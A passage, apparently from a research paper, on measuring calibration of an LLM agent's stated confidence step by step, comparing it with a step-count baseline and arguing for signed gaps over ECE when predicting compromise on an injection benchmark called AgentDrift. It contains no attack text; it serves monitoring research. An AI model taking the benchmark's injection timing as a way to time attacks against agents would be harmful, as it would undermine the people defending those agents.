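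Their protocol is stricter in other respects, as it adds a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. In a test on 300 HotpotQA questions, this baseline had a calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.125 for the agent's stated confidence. Such a baseline would be essential on AgentDrift, because injections there nearly always come at step 2 or 3.

The protocol also includes the signed difference between mean forecast and observed frequency at each step. In the same test, stated confidence was 17 percentage points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6. A single recalibration curve for all steps reduced the overall calibration error to 0.028 but left the errors at late steps almost unchanged.

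However, a large ECE at one step doesn't prove that the forecasts are miscalibrated there. When Lin and colleagues simulated forecasts that were perfectly calibrated at every step, the ECE of the worst step was still typically 2.2 times the overall ECE. Small groups affect the signed gap less than they affect ECE, so the signed gap suits compromise prediction, where few runs may remain at risk after the first steps.
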